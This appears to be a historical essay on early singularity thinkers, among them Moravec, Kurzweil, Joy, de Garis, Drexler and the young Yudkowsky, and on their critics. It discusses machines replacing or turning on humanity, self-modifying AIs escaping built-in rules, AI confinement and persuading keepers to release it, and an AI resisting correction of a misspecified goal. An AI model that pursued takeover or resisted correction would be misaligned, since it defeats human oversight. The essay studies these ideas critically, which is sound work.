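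Kurzweil worried much less about a superintelligence turning against people, although he expected technological progress to "literally get out of our control" and people to lose the illusion that they could pull the plug on the machines. Unlike Good, he did not make his promise conditional on controlling them. When his imaginary reader suggests that people stop building the machines, he answers, "We can't stop. The Law of Accelerating Returns forbids it!" He did say that people must work hard to apply technology to human values. But he presented survival mainly as a forecast, whereas Good had presented it as a reason to build the machines. Vinge had warned against claiming, as Kurzweil did, that the singularity is both good and nearly inevitable.

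Kurzweil would not need a plan for controlling superintelligence if people became the superintelligence themselves. But people would have to merge with machines before separate machines became much more capable than them, and his own timeline did not guarantee this. He expected $1,000 computers to match the brain in the early 2020s, but the tiny robots to be ready only around 2030. He also thought that a computer that reached the human level would "necessarily" go past it. People might therefore have to rely on the goodwill of separate machines for at least several years.

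Kurzweil still forecast human-level AI by 2029 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects people to merge with AI by 2045 and so multiply their intelligence a billionfold. He told Fortune in 2026 that AI is "a way of us expanding who we are". His 2029 forecast now looks much better than most of his critics expected. But AI is arriving in machines separate from people first, and nobody has yet built the robots that were supposed to connect it to the brain.

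## Objections to Moravec and Kurzweil, 1988–2000, and the charge of religion

Merging with machines would save people only if they survived the process, and Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, doubted that they would. He reviewed Moravec's *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in February 1990 and found the book's robot surgeon horrific.

### Machines without minds

Penrose's complaint was that Moravec treated a disputed assumption as settled. He listed three views that a reasonable person might hold about brains and computers:

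- Thinking is computation, and consciousness comes with it, whether a brain, a computer or a set of cogs and wheels does the computing.
- A computer could imitate everything the brain does, and could control a robot just as a person would, but the imitation would not be conscious. The philosopher John Searle held this view.
- The brain does something that no present kind of computer can even imitate, and consciousness depends on it. This was Penrose's own view.

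Penrose admitted that if thinking is computation, people would eventually have to face something like Moravec's future. If his own view was right, computers would remain servants. But he was alarmed by the possibility that Searle was right and people like Moravec would get their way. Machines would then outdo and replace people, and consciousness on Earth would give way to "insentient robots", leaving a world that Good had valued at zero.

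The objection applies only to some kinds of rescue. A robot with no inner life could still deflect an asteroid or produce enough food for everyone. But uploading people would not save them if the uploads were not conscious, and a galaxy of unconscious machines would preserve human culture with no one to experience it.

Moravec's button did not reassure Penrose, who thought that people could lose a small part of the cortex without noticing. As the surgeon removed more, he argued, less of the patient would remain to notice the next loss, so the patient's awareness could fade entirely even if every test succeeded.

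He also cited Moravec's remark that the sensory and motor parts of the brain may have a million times the effective computing power of the conscious part. He asked why, if computation produces consciousness, only the less powerful part is conscious.

Penrose based his own view on an argument in his book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). The logician Kurt Gödel had proved that for any fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, *F*, that is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true sentence *G*(*F*) that *F* cannot prove. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that *G*(*F*) is true, so Penrose concluded that the mathematician is not merely following *F*. Since this works for every *F*, he thought that mathematicians are not following any program.

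McCarthy (1990) answered in a review of the book that constructing such a sentence takes a one-line program. A computer could therefore do to Penrose whatever he did to it. If he said that he used no fixed system, the computer could decline to use one too. There is also a gap in the argument. What Gödel's reasoning establishes is

*F* is consistent → *G*(*F*)

and *F* can prove that as well. To get any further than the machine, the mathematician must know that *F* is consistent, and nobody could know this about a set of rules as complicated as a brain's.

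During an online argument that followed Penrose's review, Neal (1990), in *Re*, described what might count as evidence for Penrose's view. No program can decide in every case whether a given set of rules for rewriting strings of symbols will turn one string into another. If people gave Penrose harder and harder examples of this problem, and he always announced the right answer within a reasonable time, it would be fair to conclude that his brain does something no computer can. Nobody has shown such a talent. If a computer proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be hard to square with Penrose's prediction that computers would never achieve genuine insight or intelligence. He could say that the computer did so without understanding, but that would move him towards Searle's view, which he thought led to the dismal future.

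Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. For the sake of argument, he granted everything Kurzweil predicted about computing power and said it was irrelevant. He asked readers to imagine a man who cannot play chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols, he looks up which symbols to pass back, and he wins games without knowing that they are games. Searle argued that if the man does not understand chess by following the rule book, neither does any computer by following a program. He had first made the argument in 1980, using written Chinese instead of chess.

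Searle thought that Kurzweil had confused simulating a thing with producing it. A perfect simulation of the stomach will not digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious. Kurzweil also forecast that people would come to believe machines that claimed to be conscious. This did not impress Searle, because he could already make his computer print "I am conscious".

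In a letter in The New York Review of Books the following month, Kurzweil pointed out that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza. He was proposing parts that do the same job as the originals, as implants for deafness already did. He also argued that the man in the room is only one component. Kurzweil understood English although none of his neurons did, and the room's understanding would likewise belong to the whole system, including the billions of notes the man would have to write.

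Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, also took this line. He estimated that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of work to produce each second of conversation. This looks low, since on Moravec's own figure of 100 trillion operations a second for the brain, a man doing one a second would need about three million years. Kurzweil added in a longer reply that Searle's argument would also imply that the brain understands nothing, because the chemicals passing between neurons mean nothing by themselves. Angelica (2001), in *RE*, posted excerpts from this reply to a mailing list.

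Searle answered that the phrase "functionally equivalent" hides the problem. His pocket calculator is equivalent to him at producing sums, but it doesn't have the thoughts he has while adding. He accepted that a conscious machine could in principle be made of something other than neurons. But it would need the brain's power to cause consciousness, and engineers would first have to find out how the brain does this, just as the makers of artificial hearts had to know what a heart does.

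That concession leaves the two men closer on implants than either admitted, but it weakens Kurzweil's case for backups. Searle noticed that Kurzweil defended himself by citing working implants, although his book promised that people would be "software, not hardware". An implant that works inside a living brain is some evidence that people could survive with artificial parts, but not that anyone could survive as a file.

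In his letter, Moravec proposed a theory of where an inner life comes from, which might also answer Penrose's question about the conscious millionth. Observers attribute beliefs and feelings to people, and people can make such attributions too. Moravec argued that a system able to attribute beliefs and feelings to itself therefore has them from its own point of view, whatever outsiders think. Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had objected that, with a sufficiently contrived interpretation, anyone could find the same pattern of activity in a rock. Moravec accepted this and thought there might well be minds in rocks, but that the interpretations needed to reveal them are too complicated for us.

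This reply is brave but awkward for someone offering to save people. If any rock contains a person's mind under a suitable interpretation, that person already survives there and does not need the surgeon.

### Descendants or replacements

Weizenbaum saw little point in arguing about whether such machines were feasible, because doing so only spurred people on. He objected to what Moravec's predictions implied about human beings. He told Platt that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and elsewhere wrote that Moravec was aiming at a "final solution" to the question of humanity. In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation first published in German in 2000, Pörksen asked him to justify the comparison.

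Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, said he did not suppose that Moravec practised the Hitler salute in front of the mirror, but he was concerned about how people were described. He argued that the Nazis' portrayal of Jews as vermin had helped to make mass murder seem legitimate. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called the brain a "meat machine", and English uses "meat" for dead flesh, which people may fry or burn as they please. In Weizenbaum's view, someone who believes that a person is only an information-processing machine may find it bearable for a better machine to replace the person. He saw in both National Socialism and Moravec a low view of existing people and a fantasy of perfect new ones, and in Moravec's version people vanish at the end.

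Pörksen objected that people have long compared the heart to a pump without harm, and that nobody is helpless before a metaphor. Weizenbaum agreed that such comparisons are useful and that science needs them. He wanted to remove only the words "nothing other than". But he still held that people can be helpless before metaphors, and reminded Pörksen of the crowds that had cheered Hitler.

The comparison is unfair as an account of what Moravec wanted to do to people. He proposed to pension them off in comfort, and he told Platt that they would choose their robots freely in shops. The narrower charge, that his way of describing people makes their disappearance easier to accept, has more merit. He called the body "mere jelly" and the takeover "swift and painless". When Platt asked about people who did not want such progress, Moravec said they would "get used to it".

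Weizenbaum was also troubled that ideas like these circulated at leading universities and that Harvard University Press had published the book. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, McCarthy (1986) had advised the press to publish it because readers would find many of the ideas interesting, though they would probably be convinced by only some. Penrose wished the book had clearly distinguished established science from speculation.

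Moravec answered the charge that he was planning an extinction by saying that the machines would be humanity's descendants. He told Platt that they would no more mean the end of humanity than a new generation of children means the end of its parents. He also thought that robots were more likely than biological children to bring their ancestors back to life.

The comparison with children is incomplete, because parents die of old age whether or not they have children, while Moravec's machines would take the place of human children who could otherwise have been born. Some people now welcome that. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a guest's recollection of a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host marvelled that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about reproducing biologically.

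Moravec has kept to his view. 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article, describes a rare interview he gave that year, at 77. He said that no species lasts forever and that he saw no evil in machines succeeding people, but he allowed that the handover might end in an Oedipal conflict, in which the machines turn on the people who made them.

In 1989 Hugo de Garis, who later led a group in Japan that tried to build artificial brains, forecast that whether to build superintelligent machines would become the main political issue of the twenty-first century. He called the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. The "Cosmists" would think it a crime on a cosmic scale to hold back the next stage of evolution. The "Terras", short for Terrestrialists, would want people to remain the dominant species on Earth and would do whatever it took to stop the Cosmists. He expected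 this conflict to become military and spread across the planet before the machines could start a war themselves.

De Garis did not believe anyone could guarantee an artilect's good behaviour. An artilect would improve itself by experiment, changing its own structure and keeping the changes that worked, which requires a standard for deciding what works. If an experiment changed the artilect's highest standard, it would have no higher one for judging the result, except perhaps whether the new artilect survived. A rule against harming people might not last long under such conditions, so he dismissed Asimov's laws of robotics as unsuitable for machines that alter themselves at random.

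He considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their machines there and bear the consequences themselves. The Terras might refuse even that, because the artilects could come back. He also thought the danger justified setting up at least a rudimentary world government within a generation, since armies would otherwise insist on building artilects before their enemies did.

If de Garis was right, trying to save humanity with superintelligent machines could start a world war before anyone finished building such a machine. His forecast depends on people taking the prospect seriously in time and caring enough to fight over it. Moravec instead expected people to buy a cleaning robot, then a more talkative one, and to like each model better than the last.

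### Joy's warning and Kurzweil's defences

Bill Joy was harder to dismiss as an enemy of technology, because he had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. He met Kurzweil at a 1998 conference that Searle also attended, and left with an early copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000, Joy accepted much of the forecast but did not accept that it was good news. He thought that by about 2030 computers might be powerful enough to make Kurzweil's and Moravec's dreams possible.

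Joy doubted that anyone who moved into a machine would remain themselves, or even human, and he denied that the robots would be our children in any sense. He cited the observation in Moravec's *Robot* that species rarely survive an encounter with superior competitors. Moravec had used it to explain why people would have to give way, but Joy took it as a reason not to create the competitors.

Joy also feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of small groups who needed only knowledge. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large installations, so few governments have them. The products of the new technologies, unlike bombs, could also copy themselves. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would have to verify compliance on a scale nobody had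 attempted, and scientists would swear an oath like the one doctors take.

Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields would leave sick people without cures and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He argued that defenders would then lack the tools they needed. He preferred to put more money and effort into defensive technologies so that they could keep pace with the dangerous ones.

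Keeping pace is more demanding than it sounds. Let *n* be the number of people able to make such a weapon, *ε* the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and *d* the share of attempts that the defences stop. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

*nε*(1 − *d*)

If a thousand people have the ability to cause a disaster and one in 100,000 of them tries each year, there will be an average of one attack a century. If progress gives a million people that ability, there will be ten attempts a year, and defences must stop 99.9% of them to get back to one success a century. That would still leave only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred years without a disaster, so lasting safety requires defences to improve faster than the threat grows.

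So Kurzweil's reply makes a good case for speeding up vaccines and detectors, but a poor one for speeding up technology in general. The two men mostly agreed on particular cases. In October 2005 they co-wrote an article in *The New York Times* protesting against the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome and calling for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop defences against new viruses.

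Penrose had worried about a related danger a decade before Joy. In his book, Moravec suggested that computer viruses might begin to mutate and evolve by themselves, adding that "the fun has just begun". Penrose found his calm alarming. Natural selection among living things, though ruthless, has had billions of years to become stable, and Penrose saw no reason to trust a new version of it running inside computers.

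### Faster computers and better programs

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought that both the hopes and Joy's fears gave programmers too much credit. In "One Half a Manifesto", published on the website *Edge* in 2000, he attacked what he called cybernetic totalism, a set of beliefs he attributed to many of his friends and colleagues. He said its followers believed that people are patterns of information, that experience is unimportant or unreal, and that faster computers would transform life within a few decades.

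Lanier objected that hardware improves exponentially but software does not. If anything, he argued, programs get slower and more bloated as computers get faster, using up the new capacity. A small mistake can also bring down an entire large program. He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity just as the superintelligent robots were about to finish it off.

Searle's discussion of chess shows why faster hardware may help so little. If each player has eight possible moves at every turn, looking twelve turns ahead means considering 8¹² positions, or about 69 billion. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, so it would need nearly six minutes to consider them all. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only about three turns further ahead in the same time. To look much further than that, programmers need a way to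 ignore most of the positions, which faster hardware does not provide.

Penrose had raised a similar doubt about Moravec's scale for comparing robots to animals, which put the robots of the 1980s on a level with spiders. Penrose said he would like to see a robot of that size spin a web. He argued that a spider's nervous system suits the few things a spider must do, while a general-purpose computer able to do all of them would have to be vastly superior to a spider in other respects.

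Kurzweil answered Lanier in 2001, and in his writings that year he used dictation software, which he knew from his own business, to show that programs do improve. A program that recognised 1,000 words cost $5,000 in 1985, while one that recognised 100,000 words cost $50 in 2000, or 10,000 times as many words per dollar. But if the computing speed a dollar buys doubles every year, as Kurzweil said it did by the end of the century, it grows about 33,000 times in fifteen years. His example therefore doesn't show that programming improved as fast as the machines it ran on, although the word count leaves out the later program's ability to follow continuous speech.

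Kurzweil's better answer was that engineers could copy the brain and train neural networks instead of writing intelligent software by hand. Copying the brain has helped less than he hoped, but training neural networks has helped a great deal. Large networks perform better when they are trained with more computing power, which is the link between hardware and software that Lanier said was missing.

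According to 虎嗅网, Moravec says AI is broadly on the course he predicted but admits one important misjudgement. He had expected advanced AI to consist of separate modules with human-written functions. Instead, neural networks develop their own structure from data, and he had not expected them to pass for human in conversation so soon.

The same surprise undermines his plan for a safe retirement, which relied on engineers writing simple programs to set each robot company's goals. He now thinks that people have even less chance of restraining AI because they cannot fully program neural networks, and that they will have to make way for it in any case. Lanier was too confident that bad software would hold the machines back, but the methods that overcame the software problem have left people less able to specify what the machines will do.

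### Salvation by technology

Before Lanier described his opponents' beliefs in the language of the end times, the historian David Noble had argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western technology has had a religious purpose for about a thousand years. Medieval monks came to see the mechanical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam had lost, and Francis Bacon and many later inventors shared this hope. Noble saw the same hope in the builders of atomic weapons and spacecraft, in genetic engineers, and in AI researchers, including Moravec. He thought that such people neglect ordinary human needs because they are trying to escape the human condition.

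Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who had spent time among the roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, found in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis shared a pattern of belief with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers. Those writers felt out of place in a corrupt world, expected a perfect world to replace it soon, and expected to live there in purified bodies.

The parallels are easy to find in the texts:

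| Theme | In the Bible | In Moravec or Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A better body | Paul says that the perishable body will rise imperishable | Moravec's patient wakes in a shiny new body; Kurzweil's readers become software |
| Escape from death for people now living | Paul writes that "we shall not all sleep" | Kurzweil tells most of his contemporaries that they may live to see the singularity |
| Resurrection | In Daniel, many who sleep in the dust awake | Moravec's future computers reconstruct everybody who ever lived |
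| A new world | Revelation promises a new heaven and a new earth | Moravec expects an expanding sphere of pure computation |
| The guarantee | God's promise | Evolution, or the law of accelerating returns |
| Judgement | God separates the righteous from the wicked | None |

Moravec, who was raised as a Catholic and married to a biblical scholar, told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were in some ways not so different from those of early theologians. He proposed to resurrect the dead by having computers run the equations of physics backwards from the present and recover every detail of the past. Penrose called this a total misconception, because nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough, however powerful the computers.

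Later critics added political arguments to the charge. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres traced the movements' dream of utopia through AI to twentieth-century eugenics, which also hoped to perfect humanity. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, promoted both eugenics and transhumanism. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker called the outlook an ideology of technological salvation. He thought it attracted technology billionaires because it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, justifies their profits and lets them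 imagine escaping all limits, including death.

None of this shows that the predictions are false. Noble found plenty of religious feeling in the American space programme, yet its rockets reached the moon. Weizenbaum told Pörksen that natural science had become the world's dominant religion, and gave as evidence that most people believe the Earth goes round the sun although they cannot prove it. His example is an unintended counterexample, because the belief is true even though people take it on trust. Huxley's eugenics likewise cannot settle whether a computer can hold a mind.

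The critics also make objections that do not depend on a historical link to eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but cannot properly test one that is supposed to do anything at all. When Pörksen defended Moravec by comparing his machines to the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, Weizenbaum fairly replied that the age of a dream proves that it is powerful, not that it is harmless.

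The resemblance to religion can make people's enthusiasm weaker evidence for the idea. People want to hear that they will not die, and many would believe it whether or not it was true, so the number of believers is little evidence of what the machines will do. They also have a reason to believe that the machines will arrive within their own lifetimes. Geraci noted that such large promises also bring prestige and research money to robotics.

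Kurzweil later denied that he had been looking for a substitute for religion. He said he had begun studying trends in technology to time his inventions. His record of computing speeds fits that explanation, because anyone can check it and it has held up fairly well. He never had comparable data to support his promise of endless life, the part of his forecast whose date has slipped by 21 years.

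## Why some futurists wanted superintelligence before nanotechnology, 1986–2001

Kurzweil thought his readers only had to stay healthy until the machines came. Other futurists believed that people had to build a superintelligence before molecular nanotechnology arrived, because nanotechnology might destroy humanity if it came first. They got the idea of this danger from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986).

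### Assemblers and active shields

Drexler proposed machines called assemblers, which would build objects by holding molecules in place until they bonded. A sufficiently versatile assembler could also build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that copied itself in 1,000 seconds. After *t* seconds there would be

2^(*t*/1000)

of them, or about 69 billion after ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of raw materials first.

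This growth would make goods very cheap, but it would also make some accidents fatal. Machines that run on sunlight and ordinary matter might spread like pollen and consume everything alive, a danger known as "gray goo". Drexler also worried that a government with assemblers could quickly build an arsenal or release programmable germs, and that it would no longer need its people as workers or soldiers. He later argued that molecular manufacturing does not require self-copying machines, according to the biographical article *K. Eric Drexler*. That makes an accident less likely, but somebody could still build such machines on purpose.

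His defence was to fill the environment with other tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, as white blood cells hunt bacteria. He called this an active shield, to distinguish it from a wall. Suppose a shield has a chance *d* of destroying each replicator before it copies itself. One replicator then leaves 2(1 − *d*) in the next generation on average, so an outbreak dies out if *d* is above one half. But the shield must first recognise the replicator, and if that takes ten hours for a new design, there will already be 69 billion of them.

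Shield designers would therefore have to anticipate weapons that nobody had built yet. Drexler suggested tournaments inside sealed laboratories, where engineers, hobbyists and automated design programs would pit replicators and shields against each other. He took the idea partly from Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had designed winning fleets for a war game.

Automated engineering would speed up both attackers and defenders. Drexler expected AI systems that could think a million times as fast as people and do a year of an engineer's work, at eight hours a day, in about ten seconds. At that speed, a government one day ahead of its rivals would lead by more than 8,000 years of design work, although it would still have to wait for its experiments. An attacker with such systems could invent replicators faster than human defenders could study them, so the defenders would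 need similar systems.

This resembles the rescue claim, but Drexler needed much less from his machines than Good did. He distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which could pass for a person in conversation. An automated engineer might be an expert on diamond without knowing how to persuade its keepers to release it.

Drexler also described how people could work with dangerous machines. He proposed a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb that would destroy its contents if anyone opened it, so that only information could leave. He also proposed confinement and built-in rules for powerful AI systems, both of which Vinge later criticised.

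The survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators to Drexler's book. Bill Joy feared that one proposed safeguard, an active shield, might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. A novelist writing for Nanotechnology Now (2004) called the shields "seemingly suicidal", but admitted that he had struggled to think of anything better and that his own proposal was insane in its way.

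### The Extropians

Some of Drexler's most enthusiastic readers were Extropians, a mostly libertarian group who wanted to use technology to remove the limits on human life. Their mailing list began in 1991. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable copy of its archive, reproduces a list of notable members that includes Drexler, Minsky, Kurzweil, Hanson, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

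lukeprog wrote that members had agreed to keep the messages from before 1998 private, but the surviving archive also covers 1996 and 1997. Without the first five years, nobody can establish from public records who first raised most of the group's ideas. The later messages are informative enough. The writer of *A double feature on the extropians* read through them and was constantly surprised by how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk was already there.

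People in this discussion sometimes described their sources inaccurately. By an active shield, Drexler had meant something like an immune system for the planet. When somebody asked about the term in August 1999, Robert Bradbury (1999) replied that he had not read Drexler's book for a while, and guessed that it meant something like a car airbag or a soft fabric that becomes as strong as steel when a sharp object hits it.

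In 1996 Yudkowsky, a self-taught American of 17, announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list. Its "Interim Meaning Of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

The essay's opening, which Papworth (2005) quotes, explains why he thought this could happen quickly. Computing speed doubles every two years. Once computers as intelligent as people do the research, two years of work doubles their speed, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total time is

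2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

after which the speed is infinite. The argument assumes that research takes nothing but thought. If each new generation of computers also needs three months for building and testing, the time per doubling never falls below three months. In the long run speed would grow nearly sixteenfold every year, which is astonishing but not infinite.

Yudkowsky wanted to hurry because people were suffering. In the essay, he complains of dictatorships, torture, disease, old age and 150,000 deaths a day, and insists that people can end all this. At that rate, about 55 million people would die during each year of delay, or 0.9% of the six billion then alive. Someone who cares only about those six billion should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.9 percentage points. Yudkowsky did not yet see any danger of everyone dying.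 In *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls a time when he thought that "only individual lives were at stake in the future".

### Why he trusted a superintelligence

He was not worried about the machines, because he believed that "the Powers will be ethical". "Powers" was his and Vinge's word for superintelligent beings. A list member called Twirlip asked why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer, adding, "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me."

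Yudkowsky's reply (1996), posted that December, ran roughly as follows:

1. An intelligent mind acts on goals, and most goals serve other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, to blow their nose, to stop an itch.
2. It pays to question goals, because a tissue may be within reach already.
3. A mind that questions every goal will find that those evolution gave it have no justification.
4. It will therefore look for a goal that justifies itself, which would be the meaning of life and would apply to everybody.
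5. If human lives matter objectively, the machine will discover this and spare them.

He concluded that built-in laws of robotics might backfire badly by interfering with this search. He wrote that if human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the machines ground people up for spare atoms.

The chicken argument is stronger than it looks, because people can question their goals too, and most who do still eat chickens. The third step may also fail, because a machine that found no self-justifying goal might keep the goals it started with. In that case, the people who chose those goals would have made the most important decision.

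By September 1998, when he wrote *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), Yudkowsky was still sure that the machines would be ethical but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart, since efficiency might require it. He accepted that everyone he loved might die painfully, but he still wanted to go ahead. He said that whether the probabilities of these outcomes were 0% or 90% made little difference to his commitment. He argued that every generation dies and that some generation would eventually have to choose between the singularity and extinction, so there was no point in delaying the choice.

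Putting it off would at least have given people time to find out whether 0% or 90% was nearer the truth.

### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky had meanwhile found a second reason to hurry. He recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* that in 1997 or 1998, technology enthusiasts were arguing about whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders. Some expected defence to be easy, with unassailable walls of diamond-like material. He answered that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, that "offense has had defense beat since 1945", and that people could not even secure computer networks in which they could inspect every bit. During this argument he noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth might be at risk. He then decided to run "full steam ahead on AI" so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He later noted, with some embarrassment, that he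 had been planning to do that anyway.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) argued that "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." Yudkowsky proposed building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed everyone. The plan would succeed if at least one superhuman being had enough power to prevent catastrophe. His argument was close to Good's opening sentence, but he named the danger and gave a date.

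He got the date by estimating when each technology would arrive if people carried on at the current rate and none of the others arrived first.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate around 2000 |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2012, later moved to 2010 or earlier |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
| Brain–computer links that make people much more intelligent | 2020 |
| Adults who had their brains modified as children start to contribute | 2030 |
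| Uploading | 2040 |

He thought that neither uploading nor modified children could come before nanotechnology, but that money and programmers could bring AI forward by ten years or more. His target was 2010, preferably 2005. Unlike Drexler, he did not rely on a shield. He expected several powerful organisations to develop nanotechnological weapons as fast as they could and use them for blackmail or attack, and he thought the features that had made nuclear war unlikely would be absent. Bostrom later argued more systematically about the order in which such technologies should arrive.

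Yudkowsky also explained how to choose between plans. In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the singularity with 50%, while another leads to war with 20% and to the singularity with 45%. He does not say which is better, but it is easy to work out. If the singularity is worth 1, war costs *L* and anything else is worth 0, the second action is better when

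0.45 − 0.2*L* > 0.5 − 0.3*L*

which means when *L* is above 0.5. Anyone who thinks the war at least as bad as the singularity is good should therefore take the safer action. The example treats every singularity as a success, however, and Yudkowsky wrote that people could not afford to be picky about which kind they got. If half of the singularities killed everyone, most of the case for racing would disappear.

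The plan also needed a machine that would not get stuck around the human level. Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, had no doubt that people would build human-level AI but did not expect it to become vastly superhuman straight away. In *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised in Hanson's discussion of Vinge. He answered that an AI gets more intelligent by making its own code more efficient, and that each gain helps it to find the next. In a simplified version, a gain of 1 leads to a further gain of *r*, then *r*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, the gains add up to

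1/(1 − *r*)

or 2 if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9, and then the machine is stuck. If *r* stays at 1 or above, the gains never die away.

Yudkowsky admitted that human beings might be evidence for More's view, since they all have roughly the same intelligence and perhaps every mind gets stuck there. But genes and growing cells, not human intelligence, wire the human brain, and people have never been able to rewrite themselves and see how far they would get. He expected an AI to get stuck earlier, before it understood its own design, and then to quickly pass the human level. He said several times that More could be right, but thought any halt at the human level would last at most about ten years, which would still have been long enough to ruin his timetable.

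If nanotechnology came first, he wanted survival stations in space and a crude seed AI, designed in advance, that could make up for its stupidity by running on the enormously powerful new computers. He also considered how to preserve knowledge of AI in Australia through a nuclear war. He put the survival of the species ahead of that of individuals, including himself, because he thought any surviving civilisation would eventually build a superintelligence.

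He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, but nobody had built a general-purpose assembler by December 2026, while AI had made enormous progress. His forecast may have been wrong partly because nanotechnology had too few critics. When Garfinkel, Drexler and Levy (1990) debated the subject in the *Whole Earth Review*, four years after the book came out, the editor Kevin Kelly remarked that nobody had publicly questioned whether the proposed science would work.

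### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

In September 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropian list how the Extropy Institute and Drexler's Foresight Institute had begun, who had paid for them and what their charters contained. His plan required a similar nonprofit organisation. He guessed it would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years, and he was "extremely reluctant" to found it himself.

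Yudkowsky nevertheless founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 to build a seed AI, together with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supported his work. He had originally wanted volunteers to develop the basic software in public and an industry to grow up around it, but he now thought that a small private team might be able to build the AI. Superintelligence was meant to avert the danger from nanotechnology, so the institute did not start out as an AI safety organisation.

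In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000, revised April 2001), Yudkowsky recalled once being sure that superintelligent meant "super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but he considered it unknown whether such ethics would amount to kindness and love.

*Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published later in 2001, therefore treats the machine's goals as something its designers have to get right. Yudkowsky wanted to build a machine whose main goal was to benefit people, rather than restrain a hostile one. Everything else, including the machine's own survival, would matter only as a means to that goal.

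He expected the programmers to describe this goal badly, so he proposed that the machine treat their description as evidence about what they were trying to describe. For example, they might tell it to make people happy, and later notice that it plans to drug everyone. If the machine considered the original words final, it would have a reason to resist correction, because a new goal would mean fewer happy people. Treating the words as an imperfect hint would give it a reason to welcome the correction as further information about the goal it already had.

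This improves on Good's proviso, because Yudkowsky wanted to build in the willingness to accept correction while the machine was still weak enough for people to test it. But the programmers must also specify what counts as evidence and whose corrections the machine should believe. If they get that wrong, the machine may have no reason to let them fix it. The plan also added difficult, time-consuming design work to what had been a race for speed.

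### His later account of the mistake

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he reconstructs an argument from 1997 that had seemed to him inescapable. Let *m* be the chance that life has meaning. If it does, let *A* be the value of building a superintelligence and *B* the value of not building one. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. The advantage of building is then

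*m*(*A* − *B*) + (1 − *m*) × 0

so people can ignore the possibility that life is meaningless. As they have argued about its meaning for 2,500 years without success, they should build a superintelligence to find the answer.

The algebra is correct, but it does not show that *A* is greater than *B*. For that, Yudkowsky relied on the assumption that the machine would discover what was right and then do it. He later realized that he had imagined "should" as a force that would bind any mind that understood it. But a historian can understand exactly what a crusader considered right without wanting to join a crusade, and a superintelligence could likewise understand human morality perfectly and still pursue other goals.

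Yudkowsky warns that he does not trust his memory of all this, but the old messages largely support it. His 1996 post and the later *Singularity Analysis* both say that the possibility of a meaningless universe can be left out of the calculation.

He also blames the deadline. With so many lives at stake, he had thought that he must proceed with the best concepts available. He now replies that good reasons for hurrying don't prevent the consequences of a mistake. He is right that urgency is not evidence that a plan will work, but hurrying can still be justified. If nanotechnology had been certain to kill everyone in 2010, a hastily built machine with a one-in-ten chance of turning out well would have been worth trying.

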